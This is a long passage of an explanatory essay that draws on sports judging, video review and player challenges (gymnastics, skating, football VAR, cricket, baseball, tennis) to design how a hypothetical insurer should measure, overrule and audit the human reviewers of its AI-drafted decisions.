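Fitting a separate curve for each apparatus lets us compare a 1.0 on the pommel horse with a 1.0 on the vault, but it assumes that the judges on both are equally good. If every pommel horse judge were careless, the spread would be wide and they would still score about 1.0. Mercier and Heiniger acknowledge that their method compares judges with one another and not with an absolute standard.

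### Why FIG stopped scoring judges on rankings

An earlier version of the program also scored judges on whether they put the best gymnasts, whose ranking decides the medals, in the right order. Mercier and Heiniger tested this idea by simulating 1,000 equally skilled judges marking the eight finalists in the men's floor exercise at the 2016 Olympics. They scored each judge's ranking in three ways.

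The simplest ranking score counted how many pairs of gymnasts the judge had put in the wrong order. But it gave a swap between gymnasts 0.1 points apart the same weight as one between gymnasts a full point apart. When the researchers weighted each swap by the gap between the gymnasts, the ranking score largely repeated what the marking score already showed. When they also gave more weight to the top places, the score rated good judges poorly for one unlucky slip near the podium and rated erratic judges well when they happened to get the medallists right.

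FIG objected that a judge who ranks everyone correctly but marks everyone too generously isn't applying the Code of Points, so it dropped ranking scores.

This objection is weaker when raters choose the better of two AI answers, because the developer uses only their ranking. The weighting problem still applies, though, because picking the worse of two nearly equal answers is a much smaller mistake than preferring a dangerous answer to a safe one.

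### Flagging unusual marks

The program also flags single marks that are surprisingly far from the control score. It flags a mark when the absolute error exceeds both 2 × σ(c) × M and 0.1.

Suppose the typical spread for a routine is 0.3. A precise judge with an overall score of 0.5 then has a limit of 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3, while an erratic judge with a score of 1.5 has a limit of 0.9. The better judge has the stricter limit because the flag is meant to find marks that are out of character for the judge who gave them, even though this looks unfair.

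A limit of 0.6 for everyone would do this badly. The erratic judge's errors have a typical size of 0.45, so about 18% of that judge's honest marks would be off by more than 0.6 by chance. The precise judge's honest marks would almost never be off by that much, and that judge could add 0.5 to a friend's mark without being flagged. Individual limits would flag about 5% of each judge's honest marks.

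The individual limits give an erratic judge more room to cheat. A judge may also have few flags only because they are erratic. FIG therefore needs the overall score to keep erratic judges away from important events, and the flags to monitor precise judges.

Mercier and Heiniger found that the rule flagged about 5% of marks, or roughly 3,900 in their artistic gymnastics data. That is only slightly more than a bell curve would produce if nobody cheated. Most were probably ordinary mistakes, and in some cases the flagged judge may have been right and the rest of the panel wrong. FIG later reviews video of performances with large disagreements, and its disciplinary body imposes sanctions only in rare, egregious cases.

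The people who check reviewers also need some checking. Mercier and Heiniger found that each technical committee used two to seven members to set control scores from video. Some committees agreed on a score by discussion and others took an average. Members could know the judges' marks and might be friends with the judges. An insurer should have its experts decide the right answer before they learn what the reviewer decided or who the reviewer was.

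### Skating ranks its judges

The skating union will choose World Championship judges using rankings from a related system, developed with a partner called Maelstrom. Slater reported in June 2026 that the system had analysed three seasons of marks from 84 competitions and more than 500 judges. The union plans to extend the rankings to other major events.

The announcement gave no formula, but Maelstrom's presentation to the union's congress included some results. According to notes on the Golden Skate forum, about 15 to 20 of the 51 judges at the 2026 Olympics showed statistically significant bias towards their own country's skaters. If Maelstrom used the usual 5% threshold for significance, chance would explain no more than about three of those. The notes also describe a plan to add expert feedback to the statistics, because a judge who differs from the average is sometimes the one who is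 right.

Using the rankings for appointments gives judges a strong reason to care about their scores. It also makes the choice of control score more important, because judges will try to match whatever the union measures them against.

### Marking to the average

When the federation measures judges against the panel, a judge does best by predicting the panel's mark. Suppose a judge sees a fault that the other judges can't see from their angles. The judge thinks the routine deserves 8.0 but expects the panel's median to be 8.3, and the typical spread is 0.15. An honest mark of 8.0 would earn a marking score of –2, while a mark of 8.3 would earn 0.

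If the judge's nine other marks that day each have a marking score of 1 or –1, the judge's overall score is 1.14 with the honest mark and 0.95 with the conforming one. The judge looks better for withholding the kind of information that a panel exists to collect. If several judges do the same, their marks will move closer together, and the statistics will improve even though the panel's scores have become less accurate.

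Skating fans suspect that this happens. A contributor to the forum thread *Scoring bias at the national level* uses the term "corridor judging" for judges' wish to stay close to the rest of the panel. This is an outsider's impression, but the rope skipping and gymnastics experiments showed that judges conform when they can see one another's marks, and an experienced judge can often guess those marks.

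Small panels add another problem, because the median includes the mark of the judge being tested. On a panel of three, one judge's mark is always the median, so that judge appears perfectly accurate. An organisation with small panels should compare each reviewer only with the other reviewers' marks. This removes the bias in the reviewer's favour but not the incentive to conform.

A better control score would remove more of the incentive, but senior people don't necessarily produce one. Mercier and Heiniger found that outside panels and superior juries were, on the whole, no more accurate than ordinary judges, and sometimes less accurate. They recommend adding these officials' marks to the panel's during a competition and using video to settle doubtful cases afterwards.

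### Bias inside the permitted range

Skating has long checked whether judges' scores fall within a "corridor", a permitted distance from the panel's average. According to *Scoring bias at the national level*, a judge with too many errors at a competition receives an "assessment", which stays on record for two more seasons. A third assessment leads to demotion.

The corridor can be wide. One contributor to the thread calculated that for a pair's free skate, a judge could be 12 points away from the panel on the three programme marks together without triggering a review. A judge could therefore easily help a compatriot while staying inside the corridor.

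The union's disciplinary commission ruled on such a case in December 2023, according to ISU's *Disciplinary Decisions*. It found that Douglas Williams, an American judge at the 2023 World Championships, had shown national bias in marking three American women, although his marks were within the corridor. Marks "need not be outside the corridor before they can be considered as bias", according to the decision as quoted in *Scoring bias at the national level*.

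Andrea82, in *Scoring bias at the national level*, reported that Williams received only a warning, partly because he had no earlier warnings. The commission, by the same account, did not find that he had marked down the Americans' rivals. According to figures another contributor took from the decision, his programme marks for the three women in the free skate were on average 0.66, 0.73 and 0.57 higher than the rest of the panel's. With his marks alone, one of them, Isabeau Levito, would have scored 143.33 instead of 134.62.

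The decision makes statistical sense. Suppose a judge's errors typically measure 0.15 and the judge adds 0.2 to every compatriot's mark. Most of the errors on those marks will stay within a limit of 0.3. But an unbiased judge's average error over 25 such performances should be within about 0.06 of zero, so an average of 0.2 would be very hard to explain by chance. An insurer that checks only for large individual errors would miss a reviewer who is slightly too harsh on every claim from one neighbourhood.

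Proving why a judge's marks lean one way is harder. In 2018, the union suspended two Chinese judges, Huang Feng for one year and Chen Weiguang for two, over their marking at that year's Olympics. According to Infobae's *ISU Suspends Chinese Judges Federation Focus* (2021), the commission relied on the judges' scores alone, without video or testimony from officials.

Two other judges were not punished. Andrea82 writes that the commission suspected Michela Cesaro of hidden preferences in 2020 but could not prove them. In 2022, it cleared Akos Pethes, who admitted that his marks were anomalous and blamed his inexperience in judging pairs. Williams instead stressed how good a judge he was, which the commission treated as a reason to doubt that his marks were honest mistakes.

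A judge accused of bias can therefore plead incompetence, which is reasonable when the penalty is for misconduct. But incompetence is a poor reason to keep a judge on the panel, because the skater suffers the same harm whether the judge is biased or incompetent. The insurer should take a reviewer off a type of claim when the reviewer's errors consistently favour one side, whatever the cause, and investigate intent separately.

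### Seeded items

Seeded items avoid the problem of marking to the average, because the right answer doesn't depend on what other reviewers say. Examination boards that mark on screen use them widely. Senior examiners agree on the correct mark for some candidates' answers, and the software adds those answers to each marker's queue, where they look like any others. If a marker's marks are too far from the agreed ones, the board stops them from marking that question and a senior examiner gives them guidance. If this keeps happening, the board takes the marker off the work and other people re-mark the affected answers. Boards usually allow more leeway on an essay than on a short factual answer, much as FIG allows more on a poor routine.

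For the insurer, a seeded item would usually be a draft with a known mistake. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 50. The estimated catch rate is 60%, and the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

The reviewer's true catch rate therefore probably lies between 46% and 74%. Someone who catches 80% of errors in the long run would do this badly only about once in 1,000 tests, so the test can expose a serious problem. But it isn't precise enough to rank colleagues, because the difference between this reviewer and one who caught 35 of 50 could easily be luck. Halving the margin of error to 7 points would take 200 seeded drafts.

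Seeding takes much less time than waiting for the AI's own mistakes. If 4% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer would have to read 1,250 drafts to see 50 errors, and someone else would have to reread every draft the reviewer approved to find the errors they missed. At six minutes a draft, the rereading alone could take up to 125 hours. Reviewing 50 seeded drafts takes five hours, plus the time to prepare them.

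If the insurer seeded an average of one draft a day, it would have its 50 results after ten working weeks, and the reviewer's workload would grow by about 2%. The number each day should vary at random, because if there were always exactly one, reviewers could relax once they had found it.

Ten weeks is a long time to leave a careless reviewer unchecked, so the insurer also needs an early warning. It could act whenever someone misses three seeded drafts in a row. A reviewer who catches only 40% of errors will almost certainly have such a run within 50 seeded drafts, but so will about one in four reviewers who catch 80%. A run of misses should therefore lead to a conversation and a closer look at the reviewer's recent work rather than automatic removal.

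Seeded errors only measure what reviewers miss. As in the licensing test, the insurer also needs to know how often reviewers reject good drafts. It can find out by having someone check a sample of their rejections, which are few enough to make this affordable.

The method depends on planting realistic errors. Reviewers may catch nearly all obvious mistakes, such as a wrong date or a missing figure, and still miss the plausible misreadings that the AI produces. The best errors to plant are therefore the AI's own past mistakes, found through complaints and audits, with the names and details changed. If a reviewer approves a draft containing a planted error, the system must stop it from reaching a customer.

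### Which method suits which output

Seeded items require a right answer that experts can agree on in advance, and comparing a reviewer with a panel requires reviewers who broadly share a standard. For some AI outputs only one of these conditions holds, and for some neither does.

| AI output | Best measure of the reviewer |
|---|---|
| A decision with a checkable answer, such as whether a policy covers a claim | Seeded items |
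| Software code | Seeded bugs, each with a test that shows the bug is real |
| A summary or letter that several people grade on a scale | Marking score against the other graders, plus some items that experts have graded in advance |
| A choice between two answers that differ clearly in quality | Seeded pairs |
| A choice that depends on taste or values | The reviewer's consistency when the same pair comes up again weeks later |
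| A rare but dangerous output, such as instructions for a weapon | Seeded items in a separate test, because real cases are too few |

For graded summaries and letters, the insurer should first check how disagreement changes with quality. In a later paper, Mercier and Heiniger applied their method to eight sports, including diving, ski jumping and figure skating. In seven, judges agreed more closely as performances approached perfection. The exception was dressage, where riders guide horses through set movements. Dressage judges disagreed more about better performances, and the researchers concluded that these judges did not agree on what a good performance was.

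In that situation, a judge's distance from the median is weak evidence of skill. If graders agree about the insurer's worst letters but not its best ones, the insurer should decide what makes a letter good before it scores the graders.

For questions of taste, showing a reviewer the same pair of answers twice measures how noisy their judgments are without assuming that either answer is correct. The answers should swap positions the second time, so that someone who always picks the one on the left doesn't appear consistent. A consistent reviewer can still have unusual preferences, which is a reason to include people with different preferences in the group and to judge each of them on how reliably they report their own.

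## Deciding when a reviewer may be overruled

Even reviewers with good records make mistakes, so an organisation needs a rule for when someone else may change their decisions. Lawyers call such a rule a standard of review, and it sets how sure someone must be that a decision was wrong before changing it. The hypothetical insurer needs one standard for reviewers who want to change the AI's draft and another for senior staff who want to change a reviewer's decision.

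### Three standards of review

Under the simplest standard, the second person decides afresh, giving whatever answer seems most likely to be right without deferring to the first call. Mitchell Berman, a law professor, defended this standard for American football in Slate in 2009 and developed the argument in an article, "Replay", whose abstract appears in Blackman (2011), *The Jurisprudence of Sports and Standards of Appellate Review for Instant Replay*.

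At that time, referees in the National Football League could reverse a call only with "indisputable visual evidence". Berman compared this rule with the standard of proof in criminal trials, which allows many wrong acquittals to avoid a few wrong convictions. That trade-off makes sense if convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. But a wrong call in football does the same damage whether it is made on the field or after a replay review, so a league that wants fewer errors should let the referee choose whichever call is more likely to be right.

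Berman also considered why courts defer to earlier decisions. Sometimes they defer because the law leaves the decision to the first judge's discretion, but the NFL didn't allow replay review of judgement calls such as holding. Sometimes they defer because the first judge had a better view of the evidence, but a replay official usually sees more than the official on the field. Deference can also be meant to preserve respect for officials, but Berman thought that viewers who can see an error at home lose more respect when it stands than when someone corrects it.

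A second standard is to overturn only clear errors. An article from Villanova University compares the NFL's later "clear and obvious" rule with appeal courts' practice of overturning findings of fact only with a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". It argues that officials on the field see the play up close, and that deferring to them means they still judge the game, rather than the video.

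This standard is easier to justify on questions of judgement, where the second opinion may be no better than the first. If it is no better, replacing the first opinion with it causes delay without making the decision more accurate. The drawback is that the second person must leave in place some decisions they think are probably wrong.

Cricket leaves close calls with the umpire who made the original decision. Broadly, a batter is out "leg before wicket" if the ball hits their leg and would otherwise have hit the stumps. On review, a tracking system projects the path the ball would have taken. If more than half of the ball would have hit the stumps, "not out" becomes "out". If the ball would have missed them completely, "out" becomes "not out". In between, the umpire's decision stands, so identical balls can produce opposite results.

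This looks unfair, but the projection describes something that never happened and has its own margin of error. The umpire's opinion is further evidence. Suppose the projection alone gives a 60% chance that the ball would have hit the stumps, the umpire said "not out", and umpires are right about 70% of the time on balls like this (invented figures). If the two sources make independent errors, the odds that the ball would have hit are:

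(60 ÷ 40) × (30 ÷ 70) ≈ 0.64

That is a chance of about 39%, so "not out" is still the better answer. More generally, if both answers started out equally likely, the second person should overrule only when their own confidence is higher than the first official's accuracy on similar cases. Berman's aim of making the fewest errors therefore supports some deference whenever the first call contains information the second person lacks.

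Cricket's rule is also easier to check than "clear error". Because it depends on a measured distance, anyone can tell whether the reviewing official applied it correctly.

### How football applies "clear and obvious error"

Football uses the clear-error standard. Under IFAB's *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol*, written by the body that makes the sport's laws, a video assistant referee checks footage of goals, penalty decisions, red cards and cases of mistaken identity. IFAB's *Changes to the Laws of the Game 2026/27* added red cards that follow a clearly wrong second yellow, and let competitions add clearly wrong corner kicks. The procedure has five steps:

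1. The referee makes a decision as if there were no video assistant.
2. The video assistant checks the footage and usually stays silent unless it shows a "clear and obvious error" or a serious incident that the referee missed.
3. If it does, the video assistant recommends a review, and the referee decides whether to hold one.
4. On a question of fact, such as where a foul took place, the referee can usually rely on the video assistant's description. On a question of judgement, the referee should usually watch the replay on a monitor beside the pitch.
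5. The referee makes the final decision.

The referee must make a decision first and may not leave a hard one to the video. IFAB expects that doing so would make referees indecisive, lead to too many reviews, and cause serious problems if the technology failed. A reviewer who approves difficult drafts because a senior colleague will look at them later creates the same risk.

In England's Premier League, a five-member panel assesses the results. It consists of three former players or coaches, one representative of the league and one of the referees' organisation. The members first vote on whether the referee was right. If they decide the referee was wrong, they vote on whether the error was clear and obvious. The Premier League says they discuss the clips together before voting, so their votes may agree more than separate judgements would.

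By the panel's standard, video review corrects most errors. Premier League's *Other leagues in the world look up to our referees* (2025) reported that video review raised the share of correct key decisions from 85% to 96% in 2023–24, and from 86% to 96% in 2024–25 up to early February. But the league's counts for 2023–24 account for only part of that season's gain. They include 113 wrong decisions by referees and their assistants, which implies about 750 incidents at 85% accuracy. The 58 correct changes listed could therefore have added at most about eight of the eleven percentage points.

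The next table gives full-season counts from a BBC Sport article republished by Adom Online.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed after review | 116 | 110 | 108 | 105 |
| Missed interventions | 27 | 25 | 13 | 20 |
| Wrong interventions | 11 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Good advice rejected by the referee | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total errors in video review | 38 | 31 | 18 | 25 |

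A strict standard would be expected to leave more errors uncorrected than it creates, and in 2025–26 there were 20 missed interventions and three wrong ones. The panel also found 29 referee mistakes that it considered too unclear for the video assistant to correct. A looser standard would have fixed some of these, but it would also have opened many correct decisions to review, and we can't tell from the counts how many of those the video assistants would have got wrong.

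The panel's own votes show how hard the "clear and obvious" standard is to apply. On eight of the 20 missed interventions, its members split 3–2 over whether the video assistant should have stepped in. In one case, all five agreed that Brentford should have had a penalty against Newcastle, but two thought the video assistant was right not to intervene.

Error counts also vary from week to week, so one bad round is weak evidence about the whole season. In November 2026, the panel found six wrong decisions in one round of matches, which equalled the record, according to *Izjednačen negativan rekord Premijer lige* (2026), a Serbian report citing the BBC. Football's authorities are keeping the standard for now. UEFA, the European federation, reaffirmed it for 2026–27 and asked for fewer long reviews, according to beIN SPORTS's *UEFA Tightens VAR Guidelines to Reduce Match Interruptions*. STV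 News reported that IFAB would spend two years reviewing how video should be used.

### The Balogun red card

The most disputed review of the 2026 World Cup came in the United States' 2–0 win over Bosnia and Herzegovina on 1 July. The US striker Folarin Balogun stepped on the ankle of the defender Tarik Muharemović, and the referee, Raphael Claus, gave no foul. The video assistant recommended a red card, and Claus watched a slow-motion replay and sent Balogun off for serious foul play. *What the Balogun Red Card Can Teach Us About AI and Judgment* (Netzer, Frank and Magnone, 2026) points out that nobody argued when automated offside technology ruled out a goal by Balogun earlier in the match.

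Whether the video assistant should have intervened depends partly on what Claus saw. If Claus missed the contact, there was no earlier judgement to defer to, and the protocol allows a review of a serious missed incident. If Claus saw the contact and thought it harmless, the decision should have stood unless it was clearly wrong, and the argument that followed suggests it wasn't.

Replay speed also matters. According to NPR's *Folarin Balogun's ban is lifted by FIFA* (2026), the video assistant looked at slow-motion footage and still images before recommending the red card. Under IFAB's protocol, officials should generally use slow motion only for facts, such as the point of contact, and normal speed to judge how forceful a foul was. A still image can show where a boot landed but not how fast it was moving. A reviewer who sees only one alarming sentence from a long AI answer has a similar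 problem, because the rest of the answer may change the sentence's meaning.

The red card brought an automatic one-match ban. On 5 July, the day before the United States played Belgium, FIFA's disciplinary committee put that ban on hold for a year's probation, so Balogun could play. *FIFA Lifts Balogun Ban, Making Him Eligible for US vs Belgium* (Dladla, 2026) reports that FIFA cited article 27 of its disciplinary code, but NPR reported that the committee gave no reason for using it. The US federation had not formally appealed, although it said it had been "engaged" with FIFA. Balogun appeared to be the first player since 1962 to play in a World Cup match after a red card in the previous one.

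CBS News' *U.S. lead scorer Folarin Balogun will play in World Cup match* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that President Trump had called FIFA's president to ask whether FIFA would review the case. FIFA rejected Belgium's appeal, according to Dladla's *Phone Call Sparked Balogun Red-Card Lift as FIFA Holds Line* (2026). The committee gave no reasons, so it had no public answer to people who suspected that the call had changed the outcome, though none of this proves that it did.

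The committee may have had a good reason, such as doubts about the slow-motion review. It could have put that reason in writing and said how serious a mistake must be to justify suspending a ban. Belgium would then have had something specific to challenge, and later players would have known whether the same rule applied to them.

### When overruling reduces errors

The insurer's AI gets 400 of its 10,000 weekly drafts wrong. Suppose reviewers who change any draft that looks wrong to them catch 60% of those errors but spoil 2% of the correct drafts. Under a stricter standard for making changes, they catch 45% of the errors and spoil 0.2% of the correct drafts. Suppose also, for the table, that changing a wrong draft always makes it right.

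| | Looser standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts corrected | 240 | 180 |
| Wrong drafts missed | 160 | 220 |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 192 | 19 |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 352 | 239 |

The stricter standard misses more errors but leaves 113 fewer wrong decisions in total. Correct drafts outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, so even a small rate of needless changes introduces many new errors.

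Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and f the share of correct drafts that they spoil. Overruling reduces errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

In other words, more than half of the changes must be right. The looser standard passes this test, since 240 of its 432 changes (56%) are right. But compared with the stricter standard, it adds 60 right changes and about 173 wrong ones, so only about a quarter of the extra changes are right.

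This doesn't refute Berman. Someone who always chose the likelier answer would not make changes that have only a one-in-four chance of being right. The reviewers in this example are overconfident, perhaps because they forget how rarely the AI is wrong, and the stricter standard compensates for their overconfidence. If they learned to judge accurately how likely they are to be right, deciding afresh would produce the fewest errors.

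The best standard also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If its error rate fell from 4% to 3%, reviewers using the looser standard would turn 300 wrong decisions into 314, and the insurer would do better without them. If the rate rose above about 11%, the looser standard would beat the stricter one. The insurer should therefore recheck the figures whenever it changes the model. The reviewers' rates may change too.

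Extra layers of review can do harm for the same reason. After reviewers apply the stricter standard, 239 of the 10,000 decisions are still wrong. If a second group then reviewed all of them using the looser standard, it would correct 143 of those errors but spoil about 195 correct decisions, leaving about 291 wrong. Even this is optimistic, because the errors the first group missed are probably harder to find.

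The calculation so far counts every error as equally harmful. If missing an error did more than about three times as much harm as spoiling a correct draft, the looser standard would be better despite producing more errors in total. That could be true of draft decisions to refuse payment for urgent medical treatment, where a needless approval costs the insurer some money but a wrong refusal could seriously harm a customer's health.

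### Who should have the power to overrule

Organisations often give senior people the power to overrule a reviewer, assuming they are more accurate. Gymnastics tried a version of this with reference judges. National federations nominated accredited judges, and a draw decided which of them sat on the execution panel. FIG chose the two reference judges itself and gave them extra influence in case the panel was incompetent or biased.

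In artistic gymnastics, the computer dropped the highest and lowest of the panel's five marks and averaged the other three. If that average was too far from the reference judges' average, and the two reference judges' marks were close enough to each other, the final score was halfway between the two averages. Suppose the panel gave 8.0, 8.1, 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4, and the reference judges gave 8.7 and 8.8. The gymnast would get 8.475, halfway between the panel's average of 8.2 and the reference average of 8.75. If all seven had been ordinary judges, dropping the highest and lowest marks and averaging the rest would have given 8.34.

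Mercier and Heiniger tested whether the reference judges deserved this influence by comparing their marking scores with the panel's. In artistic gymnastics, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). In the other disciplines with reference judges, the reference judges were either statistically indistinguishable from the panel or worse.

The test can't prove that the two groups were equally good, because a real difference could be too small to detect. Some judges also served in both roles, so the groups were not fully separate. The control score was the median mark, so reference judges who correctly resisted an error that most of the panel shared would have looked inaccurate. But FIG was the one claiming that these judges deserved more power, and the data did not support that claim.

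Mercier and Heiniger recommended keeping the extra judges, because a larger panel is more reliable, but giving their marks no special weight. They also warned that with only two reference judges, one person's mistake could have a large effect. FIG's current Olympic rules provide for seven execution judges, as many as the old panel and reference judges combined.

In football, by contrast, the video assistant has more footage, but the referee makes the final decision. In 2025–26, referees changed 105 decisions after review and rejected the video assistant's advice four times. The panel thought two of those rejections were wrong, so the other two presumably prevented mistakes. Referees also accepted three wrong recommendations. These numbers are too small to show whether the veto helps, but referees clearly use it rarely.

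The insurer should give the power to overrule to people whose changes are usually right. It can measure this by having someone else check a sample of each senior reviewer's changes without knowing who made them. A claims director who manages staff well may be no better than those staff at deciding whether a pipe burst through neglect. The director should still be able to stop the AI system in an emergency, since that decision depends on responsibility as well as skill at judging claims.

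### Rules for reviewing AI decisions

The insurer could choose a standard according to the kind of question and the harm that a mistake would cause.

| Decision | Standard |
|---|---|
| A fact that someone can look up, such as whether the policy was in force | Decide afresh |
| An ordinary judgement that is easy to reverse | Change only clear errors |
| A judgement that could cause serious or permanent harm | Two people decide afresh, and a third settles any disagreement before the decision takes effect |
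| An estimate that differs from the second person's by less than experts usually differ | Leave the first call |

The last row is adapted from cricket. If experienced assessors' estimates for the same repair usually differ by about 10%, a senior reviewer should not change a payment just because their own estimate is 5% higher. The insurer should set this margin from measured disagreement and publish it to staff, so that nobody can widen it to protect a favoured colleague.

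Anyone who changes a decision should write down which fact or line of the rubric the first decision got wrong. Under a clear-error standard, "I would have decided differently" is not enough reason to change it. On large claims, people who leave a decision in place should also have to explain why, so that ignoring an error isn't easier than correcting it.

The record should distinguish a decision the second person thought was right from one that was not wrong enough to change. Replay officials in American football and baseball already do this. As Baseball Prospectus explains, "call confirmed" means the video showed the umpire was correct, while "call stands" means only that the evidence was not strong enough to overturn the call. An insurer that recorded both as "upheld" would overestimate its accuracy. It might also use doubtful decisions as model answers when training new reviewers or the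 next version of its AI. A cluster of decisions that merely stood suggests that the rubric needs clearer wording.

When the insurer wants an independent opinion, the second reviewer should not know the first decision. This includes serious judgements, disputed cases used to measure reviewers' accuracy, and any case first decided by someone senior. In the judo experiment, judges who knew the referee's score were less likely to depart from it. Comparing the second person's confidence with the first person's accuracy also works only if the second person formed their view separately.

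Under a clear-error standard, the second reviewer eventually has to see the first decision to judge how wrong it was. They can still record their own answer first, as with an AI's draft, then change it if the first reviewer cites evidence they overlooked. For simple facts, or a complaint about one specific mistake, hiding the first decision would add work for little benefit.

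## Letting the people affected challenge a decision

Senior reviewers can correct only the mistakes they notice, and the person affected by a decision often has the strongest reason to look for mistakes. Several sports therefore let competitors or their coaches demand a review. This brings in evidence that officials may have missed, but the people choosing which decisions to challenge want a particular result and may have seen only part of what happened.

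### Baseball's two challenges

MLB umpires still call balls and strikes, but since the start of the 2026 season, the batter, catcher or pitcher has been able to challenge a call by tapping their cap or helmet. According to the league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), they must do so within about two seconds and without help from teammates or coaches. A ball-tracking system then decides the challenge using the automated strike zone, and the result appears on the stadium screen.

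Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. A team with none left at the start of an extra inning gets one for that inning.

The league set the number of challenges largely by how much interruption people would accept. In minor-league trials, games averaged 5.8 challenges when each team had three and 3.9 when each had two. Of the fans surveyed at those games, 71% wanted no more than four. The league had also tried automating every call, but in a 2023 survey of players and coaches at the highest minor-league level, 60% preferred challenges and 16% preferred full automation.

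Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, or 4.35 a game, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). The system overturned 5,686 (54%) of the challenged calls. The rate had barely moved since 24 August, when Lee and colleagues counted 8,447 challenges and an overturn rate of 53.6%.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

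Players challenge the few calls that look wrong to them, so the 54% overturn rate mainly measures how good players are at spotting bad calls. It is not the share of all calls that umpires got wrong.

Figures from before the 2026 season show how far apart the two rates can be. In 2025 spring training, players challenged 2.6% of called pitches and won 52.2% of those challenges. A law journal article, *The MLB’s Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025), estimates from earlier testing that another 5.5% of calls were wrong but stood. At those rates, players would challenge 26 of every 1,000 called pitches and win about 14 of the challenges, while 55 other wrong calls would stand. The error rate would be about 7%, and challenges would fix only a fifth of the errors.

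The overturn rate also changes with players' willingness to take a risk. In Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, a snapshot of the season up to June, players won 61% of their challenges in the first inning and 41% in the ninth. A challenge saved in the ninth inning will probably never be used, so players use it on calls they are less sure about. The drop therefore doesn't mean that umpires improve during a game. Players also won 38% of challenges on a full count, when the next ball or strike ends the batter's turn, compared with 59% on the first pitch.

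Over the full season, catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Catchers probably have the best view, and some teams told their pitchers not to challenge at all.

The challenger with the highest success rate isn't necessarily the most useful. J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia won 81% of his challenges, the best rate among catchers who made at least 75. William Contreras of Milwaukee won only 57%, but he made 185 challenges and, by the figures the Associated Press used, prevented more runs than any other catcher. Realmuto was not among the six leaders the AP listed for runs prevented.

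Even good challengers let many mistakes stand. Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, calculates that Jonah Heim captured 53% of the run value available from wrong calls he could have challenged, while the average catcher captured 40%. Lee and colleagues looked at wrong calls on pitches one to three inches from the edge of the strike zone, which are not especially close. Batters challenged roughly 19% to 30% of them, and the fielding side challenged 31% to 65%.

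Players can't see the tracking data when they decide whether to challenge a call. Their challenges followed the evidence they had at the time more closely than the pitch's exact location. Having one challenge left instead of two made little difference to whether they challenged, except when an overturn already looked likely.

### When a challenge is worth the risk

A player who challenges and loses may leave the team unable to correct a more important call later. Let q be the chance that the system will overturn the call, G the number of runs the team can expect to gain if it does, and L the expected cost, also in runs, of losing a challenge. A challenge is worth making if:

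q × G > (1 − q) × L

To justify a challenge, a player needs to be more than L ÷ (L + G) certain of winning, where L is the runs lost if the challenge fails and G is the runs gained if the call is overturned. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* sets L at 0.2 runs for every situation. If an overturn would gain 0.3 runs, the player needs to be only more than 40% certain.

*Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates L from the calls a team is likely to face in the rest of the game. It compares two called strikes, both in the first inning with two outs and two challenges left.

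| | Gain from an overturn | Cost of losing a challenge | Certainty needed | What the batter did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling Marte, called out with two runners on base | 0.782 | 0.090 | 10.3% | Let the call stand |
| Nathaniel Lowe, first pitch with nobody on base | 0.032 | 0.085 | 72.6% | Challenged and won |

Public tracking data put Marte's pitch outside the zone, so he would have won a challenge, and he would have needed very little confidence to justify making it. Lowe's challenge succeeded, but he risked more than he stood to gain, so its success doesn't show that it was a good bet.

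The last challenge is worth more than the one before it. To challenge a call for a gain of 0.1 runs in the first inning, a home batter needs to be about 47% certain the call is wrong with two challenges left and 61% certain with one. These thresholds imply that a failed challenge loses the team about 0.09 runs with two left and 0.16 runs with one. The simpler rule assumes a fixed loss of 0.2 runs, so it is too cautious if the newer estimates are right.

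In 983 games after the mid-season break, players' successful challenges recovered 0.452 runs a game out of a possible 1.347. The strategy that Pipping-Gamón and colleagues recommend would have recovered 0.536, or 18.5% more. Players following it would have made 6.14 challenges a game instead of 4.59 and won 43.8% of them instead of 54.7%. The estimate replays the recorded pitches and relies on a model of what players can see, so the real gain could differ. Still, it shows why a high overturn rate can be a bad sign: people with reasonable cases may be holding back.

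### How the threat of review changes the first call

Knowing that a player may challenge them can change the calls officials make. Tennis offers unusually good evidence because the Hawk-Eye camera system was already recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players could use it to challenge calls. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) compared officials' first calls in 109 men's matches where players could not challenge and 589 where they could, all played between 2005 and 2008.

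Once players could challenge calls, officials called more close balls "in". For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

The likely reason is that wrongly calling a ball out is more awkward to correct than wrongly calling it in. If officials call a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the challenger normally wins the point. If they wrongly call it out, they have already stopped play, so the umpire in charge must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Officials can avoid this second dispute by letting play continue when they are unsure. A leading official from the period told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to make more "in"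 calls.

The comparison is limited because tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, nearly all the matches without challenges were played earlier, and the data don't identify individual officials. In a test that allows for the small number of tournaments, neither the rise (p = 0.052) nor the fall (p = 0.256) is statistically significant by itself at the usual 5% level.

Comparing the two sides of the line gives stronger evidence. The change just outside the line exceeded the average change up to 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points (p = 0.034). This gap shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer significant when the sample included only tournaments observed both with and without challenges.

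Officials' behaviour within matches supports the explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" or "in" call, officials made that call less often on later close balls. The shift was larger after reversed "out" calls, by 8.9 points for each additional reversal (p = 0.032). Players chose which calls Hawk-Eye reviewed, so this evidence is also suggestive rather than experimental.

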